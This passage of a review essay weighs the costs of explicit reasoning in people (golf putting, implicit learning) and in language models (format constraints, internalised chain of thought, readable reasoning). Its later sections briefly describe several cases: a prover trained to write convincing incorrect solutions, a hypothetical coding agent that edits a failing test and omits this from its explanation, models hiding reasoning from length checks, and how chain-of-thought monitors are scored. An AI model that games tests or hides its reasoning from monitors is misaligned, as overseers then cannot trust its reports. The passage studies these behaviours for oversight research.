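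*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a subtler version of the objection, in which a model stops early because the full solution would be too long. This could explain a missing or shortened list of moves, but not a wrong move near the start of a list that would have fit within the token limit. Token limits are therefore a good explanation for failures with 15 disks, but not for failures with eight. The eight-disk failures may still be slips in carrying out a method the model has learned, because every move has to be right.

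The dispute is a reason for caution about Gong and colleagues' theory-of-mind results, where the limit on responses was even tighter. The apparent harm from long reasoning there could be a false loss like the 2-point one on MATH-500, but much larger.

### Tests that are nearly too easy

The difficulty of the test also affects the result. Suppose reasoning corrects half of a model's mistakes and spoils 3 percent of its correct answers. A model that starts at 95 percent accuracy loses about a third of a percentage point, while one that starts at 50 percent gains 23.5 points. A small loss on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of how reasoning affects performance on harder ones.

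The palindrome results in *SyntaxBench* also depended on the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B had to say whether a string reads the same forwards and backwards after seeing zero, one or four solved examples.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off (% correct) | Reasoning on (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Reasoning improved performance when the model had no examples but reduced it when there were some. Marking doesn't explain the loss with four examples, because the marker could read every response, and the difference is too large to be chance. Nearly all of the loss came from the model rejecting real palindromes. The model recognised 90.75 percent of them with reasoning off and 77.25 percent with it on.

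So the 6.6-point loss is real for that prompt, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes this model worse at palindromes. *SyntaxBench* also warns that switching the reasoning mode changes the chat template and the output length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Does asking for a format make models worse?

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. A developer can ask for JSON and can also enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

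Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that requiring models to answer in a set format made their reasoning less accurate, and that stricter formats generally reduced accuracy more. Llama 3 8B solved 75.1 percent of GSM8K problems in ordinary text, 64.7 percent in JSON and 48.9 percent in JSON with prescribed fields. However, strict formats often helped on classification tasks.

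Some of the largest losses came mostly from how the comparison was set up, not from the format itself. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 did badly in JSON mode because it put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. The experiment had accidentally compared a chain of thought with a direct answer.

Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.0 to 23.4 percent when the researchers prescribed the fields of its JSON responses. Sixty percent of those responses were unreadable, which is close to the 63.6-point drop in accuracy. The researchers concluded that unreadable output was not the main cause of the losses in general, since some models produced almost none and still did worse.

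Kurt argued in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One prompt for the letter task told the model to "use the tool" without saying what the tool was or mentioning JSON or the fields. The marking method also changed the score for the same ordinary text responses, from 35 percent with a strict marker to 57 percent with the language model Tam's group had used and 61 percent with more flexible rules.

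When Kurt gave Llama 3 8B the same improved prompt with and without constrained decoding, it scored 77 percent with the constraint and 73 percent without it. The 4-point difference is only six of the 150 test questions, and Kurt works for a company that sells constrained-decoding software, so the result is weak evidence that constraints help. But it does show that the original drop to under 10 percent came from the setup.

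Larger studies have since tried to separate the loss caused by asking for a format from the loss caused by enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models and four commercial ones. For the open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. On MATH-500, the average loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points when a language model marked the answers, because the original marker had missed correct answers in unfamiliar notation. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format that wasn't enforced.

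*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The test used only 200 school problems, which are easy enough that the models may be able to follow a request for JSON and still solve them. The results therefore don't contradict Lee's results on harder tests.

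In theory, enforcing a format should not hurt at all if the reasoning has already finished. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this for cases where the correct answer fits the format. Suppose that after reasoning, a model would give the right answer 60 percent of the time, a wrong but readable answer 20 percent of the time and something unreadable 20 percent of the time. If the constraint removes the unreadable answers, the chance of a right one becomes

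$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 0.75$$

The proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't cover a constraint that changes the reasoning. In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. Reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely.

Requiring a format may reduce accuracy partly by making the model reason less. In Lee's data, 71 percent of formatted responses were shorter than the unformatted response to the same question. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made a response much shorter or much longer. Lee's group recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step.

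Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tried to remove the remaining unfairness by writing a prose prompt that asked for the same information as the JSON prompt. On 100 hard mathematics problems, four models scored as follows:

| Percent correct | JSON | Detailed prose | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
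| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | not reported | 56.2 |

Haiku's 36-point loss came mostly from responses that ran out of tokens, which fits Lee's finding that the same model lost nothing with shorter formats. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget and no unfinished responses. It also lost about 9 points with detailed prose, so about 9 of the 28 came from the longer instructions and the other 19 or so from the JSON.

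### Which losses survive

GPT-4o's loss on artificial grammars remains after correcting for spontaneous reasoning. Ariel and colleagues list Liu's study among those that asked for the answer only, but Liu's group also cut off direct answers after 10 tokens. A model that began to reason would have been cut off before answering and marked wrong, so the limit could only have lowered the direct-answer scores. Unequal compute doesn't explain the loss either, because chain of thought used more compute and still scored lower. The loss may still depend on the prompt, since each task had only one prompt of each kind.

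The losses in following exact instructions are also hard to attribute to the comparison, because Senthil Kumar changed only the reasoning mode. Lenient marking would make no sense there, since the test measures the form of the answer. If the models sometimes reasoned with the mode off, the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

Of the losses measured under format requirements, GPT-4o-mini's loss of about 19 points is the most convincing. The average loss of 6.6 points in the open models Lee tested also remains with better marking, though part of it may come from shorter reasoning. The evidence on current commercial models is limited. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition mathematics dropped from 96.2 to 91.0 percent when it had to use JSON, but the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

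### A fair test

A fair test would compare the same model with and without written reasoning. The researcher would collect direct answers both by forcing them and by asking for them, and would report how many of the requested answers were long. To limit the side effects of forcing, the researcher could open the answer box in both conditions, after the reasoning in one and immediately in the other. This isn't possible with every model, because some developers don't let users write the start of the model's reply, and users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models.

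Both conditions should also use the same amount of compute. In the fraction example, the forced answer took 12 tokens and the chain of thought took 218, so the researcher could collect about 18 forced answers with the tokens used for one chain and take the most common answer. The forced answers would have to come from random sampling or different prompts, or they would all be the same. It would also help to test several limits on the length of the reasoning and report how many responses were unfinished at each limit.

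A lenient grader should score every condition, and people should check a sample of the disagreements. The test also needs several prompts, some with solved examples, because the palindrome results reversed when *SyntaxBench* added solved examples.

Many of these studies don't fully account for how the number of questions limits the size of loss they can detect. Suppose reasoning turns 6.5 percent of answers from right to wrong and 3.5 percent from wrong to right, a net loss of 3 points. A study would need about 870 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss. With 100 questions and the same share of changed answers, it could reliably detect only losses of about 9 points or more.

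Ariel and colleagues' own experiment meets most of these conditions. It used the same models throughout, both kinds of direct answer, lenient marking and 24 randomly drawn prompts per test, but it didn't equalise compute. It also used tests on which a chain of thought usually helps. Running the same design on the artificial-grammar, face-matching and vehicle tasks would show how much of the losses measured on them remains.

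## Does the cost shrink when a skill is trained under explicit control?

Most of the experiments so far imposed explicit control suddenly on a person or model that had learned to perform without it. Some of the loss in performance could therefore come from the sudden switch, and practice would remove that part. Researchers have studied this by teaching people a skill with and without rules, and by training models to write out steps and then taking the steps away. Small models can keep nearly all their accuracy at multiplication after the steps are removed. People who learn a skill from rules may be more likely to perform worse under pressure than people who learn it without them, but the evidence is thin.

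### Learning to putt without rules

If performers choke because they fall back on explicit rules, someone who never learned any rules should not choke. *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure* (Masters, 1992) tested this with 40 novices, who each took 100 putts a day for five days, up a slope from 150 cm away.

One group read instructions from golf coaching books before each practice session. Two groups had to call out a random letter whenever a metronome clicked, which left them little working memory for forming rules. This is a form of implicit learning, or acquiring a skill without rules one can state. The last two groups had no instructions or letter task and worked out how to putt for themselves.

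On the fifth day, nobody called out letters, and three of the groups putted under pressure. Masters told them that a golf expert would judge them, and that their £12 payment could rise to £15 or fall to £1. The supposed expert went behind a one-way mirror and could leave by a hidden exit, while a recording of coughs suggested he was still there.

| Practice (8 people per group) | Pressure on day five | Putts holed, compared with day four |
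|---|---|---|
| Coaching instructions | Yes | Slightly fewer |
| No instructions | Yes | Slightly fewer |
| No instructions | No | More |
| Random letters | Yes | More |
| Random letters | No | More |

The instructed group wrote down the most rules afterwards, and the letter groups the fewest. The change in the two groups that had rules and faced pressure differed significantly from the change in the other three. But neither of these two groups declined significantly on its own, and Masters describes the results as trends.

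The pressure was mild, raising heart rates by about four beats a minute. The novices were still far from expert by the fourth day, when they holed 42 percent of their putts on average. Good golfers in another study holed 78 percent from the same distance on an artificial surface. The experiment therefore tested the early stages of a skill, when nobody's stroke was fully automatic.

### Pressure or an easier task?

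The implicit learners no longer had to call out letters on the last day, and this easier task could have hidden any harm from the pressure. Masters included the unstressed letter group to check this, and it improved about as much as the stressed one. But with eight people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

Mullen, Hardy and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, had one group of implicit learners keep doing the verbal task during the pressure test. Both implicit groups went on improving under pressure, and the explicit group did not. This result is more persuasive because the researchers had expected the group doing the verbal task to suffer as much as the explicit learners. But the task might also have protected these putters during the test by keeping their minds off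 the stroke, as counting backwards seems to have done for trained putters in the experiment described earlier.

Two years later, Bright and Freedman (1998), in *Differences between implicit and explicit acquisition of a complex motor skill*, also reproduced Masters's basic result but attributed it to the change in conditions between practice and test. They found no sign that anxiety affected implicit and explicit learners differently. Oldham (2001) suggested that the two teams disagreed because their participants had practised for different amounts of time. His attempt to repeat both experiments failed because his participants did not become stressed enough, but a further experiment supported his suggestion. Mullen, Hardy and Oldham (2007), in *Implicit and explicit control of motor actions*, tested 32 people at two points during practice and again found that implicitly learned putting held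 up under pressure.

The replications mostly favour Masters, but they are small and come largely from one group of collaborators. In a meta-analysis by Cabral (2022), *The Effects of Implicit Learning, Practicing with the Expectation of Teaching*, implicit learning also had an advantage, but the other learners did not choke on average. Implicit learners did better under high pressure than under low pressure, while the comparison groups did about the same under both.

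Cabral also found that people who practised under mild pressure later kept up their performance under stronger pressure, while a control group got worse. This resembles Beilock and Carr's finding that novices who practised on camera did not choke. Cabral could not explain the benefit by changes in effort, conscious control or how threatening the situation felt. People may get used to pressure regardless of what they attend to.

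### Analogies and easy practice

Having people call out letters while they putt is a poor way to teach golf, because it makes them putt worse during practice. Researchers have therefore looked for less disruptive ways to limit the rules that people form. In analogy learning, a coach replaces a list of rules with one image. For example, the coach might tell a basketball player to shoot as if putting cookies into a jar on a high shelf. In errorless learning, a golfer starts very close to the hole and gradually moves back, because people form fewer rules when they rarely miss.

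If these methods make a skill more automatic, a second task should disturb it less. Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, express the disturbance as

$$\text{dual-task cost} = \frac{\text{score alone} - \text{score with second task}}{\text{score alone}} \times 100$$

A player who holes 50 putts alone and 45 while counting backwards has a dual-task cost of 10 percent. Kal and colleagues found 39 comparisons of implicit and explicit learning. Nine favoured implicit learning on at least one measure of performance with a second task, two favoured explicit learning, and 28 showed no significant difference. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce about one significant result in each direction for each measure. Nine is more than that, but the groups averaged only 14 people, and few of the studies reported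 enough detail for the reviewers to judge their risk of bias.

The methods also differ in how well they limit explicit knowledge. Analogy learners reported fewer rules than explicit learners in all 12 comparisons where this was measured, but errorless learners did so in only seven of 12. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) combined studies with 1,509 participants and found that errorless practice had almost no overall advantage in success rates (g = 0.05). Children and people with impairments became more accurate with errorless practice, but young adults showed no significant benefit.

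Analogies look somewhat better. *Use your imagination for better performance* (Carnero-Díaz, Pecci and Camacho-Lazarraga, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials and found that analogies had an advantage of 0.29 standard deviations over explicit instruction. Under stress, where the theory predicts the most benefit, the estimated advantage was 0.62 standard deviations but was not statistically significant. Many studies compare a single analogy with as many as 12 rules, so some of the benefit could come from having less to remember, but the advantage also appeared in trials where the two groups had similar numbers of rules.

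Another of the meta-analysis's results is hard to believe. On retention tests, implicit methods had an advantage of 7.25 standard deviations over explicit instruction. McKay and Carter (2023), in *A critical re-analysis of six implicit learning papers*, simulated a million experiments with a true effect of 3 standard deviations, and the largest effect they saw was 6.6. In the six papers they examined, all from one research group, some effects exceeded 1,000, and four of the papers contained mathematically impossible numbers. The group admitted to some misprints but stood by its conclusions. The data behind the largest published effects need checking before those effects are used to justify implicit methods.

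### When learners lose their cues

*Limiting motor skill knowledge via incidental training protects against choking under pressure* tested the effects of switching more directly than the putting studies. Students learned to press three eight-key sequences by following lights on a screen. Some saw a colour that indicated which sequence was coming. Others saw no colour and believed that the order was random.

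The students who saw the colours improved faster in practice. When money depended on each attempt, they became more accurate as the prize rose from $5 to $10, then less accurate at $20. Students who hadn't seen the colours were about equally accurate at every prize. The sequences that students had practised most were no more vulnerable to pressure than the rest, which explicit monitoring theory doesn't predict.

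In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the conditions after practice. Students who lost the colours completed only about 36 percent of sequences correctly within their time limits, far fewer than students who kept them. Students who gained the colours did about as well as those who never had any. Removing the explicit cues therefore hurt students who had come to rely on them, while students who had learned without cues could ignore them when they were added.

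This training lasted less than an hour, so it can't show whether the dependence would fade. Kal and colleagues expect explicit and implicit learners to become equally automatic after enough practice, and most of the studies they reviewed had only one practice session. Coaches have taught many experts with explicit rules, so an early dependence on rules doesn't stop people from becoming very good.

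### Rebuilding a technique

Experts sometimes return to explicit control on purpose, for instance to correct a swing that has drifted. The golfers in Toner and Moran's study putted less consistently when they did this. The study ended before the new stroke had become a habit, so the loss of consistency could have been temporary.

Even a temporary loss can take a long time to make up. Suppose a golfer takes two extra strokes a round for 20 rounds while changing her swing, and then saves half a stroke a round. She needs another 80 rounds to recover the 40 strokes she lost. The change might make sense early in her career but not a month before a championship.

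### Prompting a model and training it

A prompt can make a model write out its reasoning, much as an experimenter can make a golfer pay attention to their movements, while training also gives the model practice at it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, compared the two methods on multiplication. They gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt and trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, on 808,000 problems of each size.

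| Percent correct, by number of digits in each number | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted for answers only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, prompted to write steps | 77 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained to write steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained to write steps, then to omit them | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

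GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than GPT-4, could use written steps perfectly after training, so the steps themselves were not the reason GPT-4 failed on nine-digit numbers. GPT-2 Small had also practised only this one task, so the difference between the models reflects practice at the task as well as practice with written steps. The fairest comparison is between the three versions of GPT-2 Small.

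### Taking the steps away

The last row of the table comes from a method called stepwise internalisation. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer, 408. It writes each number starting with the units, because this makes the digits easier to predict. Deng and colleagues then delete the first token of the working and train the model to produce whatever remains. They keep deleting tokens until the model has to answer straight after the question.

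If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the tokens of the working, then after the first $s$ tokens have gone, training minimises

$$-\log P(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

This quantity is small when the model assigns high probability to the remaining working and the right answer. When $s$ reaches $m$, no working remains, and the model is doing the same exercise as one trained on answers alone. Yet the model that began with written steps gets 99 percent of nine-digit problems right, while the one trained on answers alone gets none. The steps helped the small model learn a method that it could later use without writing, which is strong evidence that steps can act as scaffolding.

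Removing the written reasoning steps too quickly made training unstable, because each deletion abruptly changed what the model had to do. Deng and colleagues therefore occasionally deleted a few extra tokens early to give the model some practice at the next stage. For seven-digit numbers, they removed eight tokens with each pass through the training data, and removing 16 gave worse results. A model that loses accuracy when a developer suddenly bans written reasoning might likewise regain some of that accuracy with gradual training.

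*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, *knowledge distillation*, which passes the reasoning from one model to another. A teacher model learns to write out its steps, and a second model learns to predict the teacher's internal activity from the question alone. The student then uses the predicted activity in place of the written steps. This method reached 97 percent accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10 percent on five-digit multiplication, where stepwise internalisation reached 95 percent.

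School word problems were harder to internalise. The last column below gives the share of the gain from written steps that survived their removal.

| Percent correct on GSM8K | Answers only | Steps removed | Written steps | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 | 43% |

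The number of steps doesn't explain this, since the working typically took 24 tokens for a word problem in the test set and 246 for nine-digit multiplication. Multiplication always follows the same procedure, while each word problem needs its own plan. A multiplication answer is also long, and the model gets another pass through its layers for every digit it writes. The answer to a word problem is usually only two tokens, so the model has to do nearly all the work before it writes anything.

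### Which tasks still need the steps?

The theory described earlier suggests where internalisation must eventually fail. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if its gates can count their inputs, because it can work out the partial products in parallel. But following a ball through a long series of cup swaps seems to require one step after another. Training can teach a model a better method, but it can't add layers. We should therefore expect that tasks like following the ball will still need written steps, or some other way of running the model for longer, once the series is long enough.

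Real models fall short of this theoretical limit. A circuit of fixed depth could in principle do 11-digit multiplication, but GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps. When Deng and colleagues removed only some of them, the model still got more than 70 percent of the answers right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. A model that needs written steps may therefore need far fewer than it first learned to write.

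Later methods that replace written steps with latent ones often still depend on written reasoning during training. *SIM-CoT* (2025) found that training was more stable when the model learned what each latent step should represent, instead of learning only from the final answer. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) lets an agent choose between latent and written reasoning on every turn, because some decisions need more reasoning than a fixed-length latent block can hold.

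None of this shows that practice removes the losses caused by written reasoning, because written steps help on Deng's tasks. The closest evidence comes from models that developers had already trained to reason. Practice seems to remove some problems, since Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models were not more likely to err after their own earlier mistakes. But some reasoning models still did slightly worse at following exact instructions and answering spatial questions about images when they used reasoning. An unfamiliar prompt can't fully explain those losses, because they persist in models trained to reason. Training on those particular tasks might still remove them.

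### Training a model to choose

A developer can also let the model decide when to reason. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) treats reasoning as a tool, so a model looking at a picture either answers at once or calls the tool first. In other methods, the first token of the response determines whether the model reasons. The developer then rewards right answers and, usually, short ones.

Such methods can greatly reduce how much a model reasons. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports that two of them, AdaptThink and AutoThink, roughly halved the length of a small model's responses without making it less accurate. In *Ada-RS* (2026), Qwen3-8B reasoned much less often before using software tools, while keeping its accuracy. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a model skipped reasoning on up to 77.6 percent of MATH-500 questions and reasoned more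 often on the harder AIME problems.

That model was more accurate when it skipped reasoning than when it reasoned. The paper takes this as a sign that the model chose well, but a model that skips reasoning on easy questions will score higher on them even if reasoning would have done no harm. The trained model also beat the original at every level of difficulty, whether the original always reasoned or never did. This is a better sign, though some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

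Models don't learn to choose easily. *Learning When to Think* explains that a mode with even a small advantage gets used more, which earns it more reward, until the other mode disappears. For example, if each round of training multiplied the odds of reasoning by 1.1, then after 50 rounds the odds would have grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{50} \approx 117$$

and a model that began by reasoning half the time would reason 99 percent of the time. The collapse can go either way. The model in *AdaThinking-E* (2026) stopped reasoning altogether, however hard the question, while a simple training method tested in *Ada-RS* left the model reasoning every time. Developers now add penalties or quotas to keep both modes in use.

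Models can also cheat by reasoning in the mode meant for direct answers, as *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes. The same problem spoils comparisons with requested direct answers. To detect hidden reasoning, the paper sets a separate length limit for each question, based on how long the model's final solution is when it reasons openly. A single limit short enough to detect hidden reasoning on an easy question would also flag answers without hidden reasoning on hard ones.

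Judging by Guan and colleagues' calculation, choosing when to reason on mathematics, science and programming questions probably does more to save compute than to improve accuracy. Choosing may help more with exact instructions, where reasoning helps models follow rules that require planning but hurts on rules about exact form. But many requests contain both kinds of rule, and turning reasoning on or off for the whole response can't suit both.

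## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

A developer can keep a model's reasoning readable by rewarding readable text in training, by running the model in a way that puts more of its reasoning into words, or by refusing to build models that reason in lists of numbers (latent reasoning). When the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded reasoning in a single language, accuracy fell very little. When OpenAI rewarded solutions that people can check, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points in an early experiment, though later work suggests much of that loss was avoidable. Running a smaller model for longer, so that it puts more of its reasoning into words, takes extra compute. It is still unknown how much performance developers lose by avoiding latent reasoning, because its published gains come mostly from small models.

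### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by rewarding correct results. It reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added a reward for sticking to one language:

$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

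A 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 words in the wrong language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward, so staying in one language raised the model's total reward as long as it didn't make the model get too many more answers wrong.

DeepSeek calls the resulting loss of performance slight. When it tested the reward separately, results in mathematics stayed about the same and results in coding were slightly worse. But the reward does little to make the reasoning readable, because it only measures which language the words belong to, so English gibberish would receive the full reward.

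The performance differences between R1-Zero and R1 don't isolate the effect of readability, because R1 was also trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and on general tasks. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME competition problems (79.8 percent against 77.9), much lower on Chinese olympiad problems (78.8 against 88.1), and much higher on a coding test (65.9 against 50.0).

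Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested a stricter rule by blocking English words while QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, worked on mathematics problems in Chinese. Without the rule, the model switched languages in 77.4 percent of its answers to these problems, but in only 0.6 percent of its answers to the same problems in English. With English blocked, its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 points, or 28 questions out of 500.

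The loss in performance therefore depends on the reader's language. Requiring this model to reason in English when the question is in English lowers its score by almost nothing, because it writes in English anyway, but requiring only Chinese for a question in Chinese lowers the score by 5.6 points.

Part of the loss probably comes from vocabulary. The model tended to use the English word "undefined" in Chinese sentences about dividing by zero. The Chinese alternatives are more ambiguous and take twice as many tokens. The model often wrote "wait" in English before checking a step, so blocking English may also have made it check less.

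Mixing languages doesn't always help. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues think it reasons better in Chinese on these questions but tends to switch to English anyway. They also trained a small program to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points. *x1* (2026) also links more mixing to better results, but the advantage was less than one percentage point on both of its tests.

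The word ban was imposed on a model that had already learned to mix languages, so the sudden change could account for some of the 5.6-point drop. DeepSeek's model had time to adapt during training, and its performance fell less, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hint. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) notes that prompts can make a model reason in a given language only if it can already sustain long reasoning in that language. In the earlier studies it describes, forcing a model to reason in a particular language reduced accuracy most for languages with little training data. People who speak those languages may have the most trouble reading English reasoning, but they would also lose the most accuracy if the model reasoned in their own language.

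### Do illegible passages do useful work?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covers 14 models and reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote meaningless phrases and random words before giving a coherent final answer. A bilingual reader can follow reasoning that switches between English and Chinese, but nobody can follow these passages. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. If models need the illegible passages to reach their answers, training them to write clearly would make them less accurate.

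The result for R1 may be partly due to how one company hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with the same code and science questions but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4 percent had scored above 7 in the original. Both companies apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. A commenter on the rerun who had also tried to reproduce the original result reports similar difficulty. The rerun covers only R1, so the strange text from the other models still needs explaining.

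The odd words might carry a meaning that only the model can use. They might help regardless of their meaning, because every token gives the model another pass through its layers. Or they might be useless leftovers that training never penalised.

To test whether the model needs the nonsense, researchers could replace it with the same number of neutral tokens. If accuracy held up, the model would be benefiting from the extra passes rather than the words. Deleting the nonsense would be less informative, because the edited text would be unlike anything the model saw in training, and that alone could cause mistakes. Researchers could also add a mild penalty for nonsense in training and check whether accuracy recovered. The language-mixing experiment doesn't settle the question, because a foreign technical term still has an ordinary meaning.

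Developers also can't assume that the models they already use to grade answers will keep the reasoning clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) took 1,761 problems that 12 models had all solved and measured how useful each model's reasoning was to weaker models. Scores from three grading models were almost unrelated to this usefulness, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02. A developer who wants reasoning that weaker models can use would have to reward it separately.

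### Training solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make a large model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they first rewarded the model only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but it started to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

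The researchers then trained the large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers stopped working. The helpful prover then had to write solutions that the small verifier could distinguish from convincing but incorrect ones.

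*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness and 60 percent for the one trained to be checkable. OpenAI says that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as correctness training did, which implies that the model started at about 40 percent.

| Training | Accuracy | How well people could judge the solutions |
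|---|---|---|
| Before either kind | About 40% | Well |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Rewarded for correct, checkable solutions | 60% | About as well as before training |

Kirchner and colleagues call the 20-point gap a legibility tax. They say they may have overestimated it, because they made the same text serve as both the model's working and its explanation. The prover had to write a clean proof straight away, whereas a mathematician can work through pages of false starts before writing one.

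The result also depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. If that pattern holds, developers would have to choose a verifier about as limited as the people they want to help.

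Checkability training also teaches a model to deceive, because the same model learns to write both correct solutions and convincing incorrect ones. As training went on, the errors in its incorrect solutions changed from obvious blunders to small, isolated mistakes. People became worse at spotting them in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get answers right. They then trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, penalizing the translator if it changed the answer. They also trained a single model to do both jobs, using a method similar to Kirchner's.

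| Model (based on Llama 2 7B) | Percent correct on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3 |

Using the translator lost about one correct answer out of 1,024. The single model lost 34.7 points, more than in OpenAI's experiment, but Llama 2 is a small model from 2023 and the double task may have been especially hard for it. Kim and Lee also suggest that the single model might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing the proof. On that view, much of the loss comes from the lack of a scratchpad, as when a model answers directly instead of using a chain of thought.

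Using a translator also adds work, because the system has to write every solution twice. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the solutions became shorter and better organised. Like OpenAI, they worked only with school problems.

### Checkable does not mean faithful

Both experiments measured whether a reader can tell if a solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues state that this ignores how the model reached the solution. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 percent of the time. This standard is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translator can get from the question to the same answer by a completely different argument.

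This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, but it matters a great deal to someone watching for misbehaviour. Suppose a coding agent makes a failing test pass by editing the test. It could then clearly and accurately explain the code it changed elsewhere and never mention the test. A checker would confirm every sentence of the explanation without finding out that the agent had cheated.

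Rewarding readable reasoning could make it even less faithful. Kirchner and colleagues share this worry, raised earlier, and prefer the idea of a separate translation partly for that reason. The language reward seems less dangerous, because a model can describe cheating in good English and still earn it. A reward that depends on the content of the reasoning gives the model more incentive to leave things out.

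### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A developer can also choose a model that has to put more of its reasoning into words, instead of modifying the text directly. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can keep more of its reasoning in its internal activations. A smaller model needs more tokens to solve the same problem, which gives a monitor more to read.

OpenAI tested this idea in December 2025 with a score called g-mean². It multiplies two success rates:

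$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears, so one that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72. Multiplying the two shares prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, while one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

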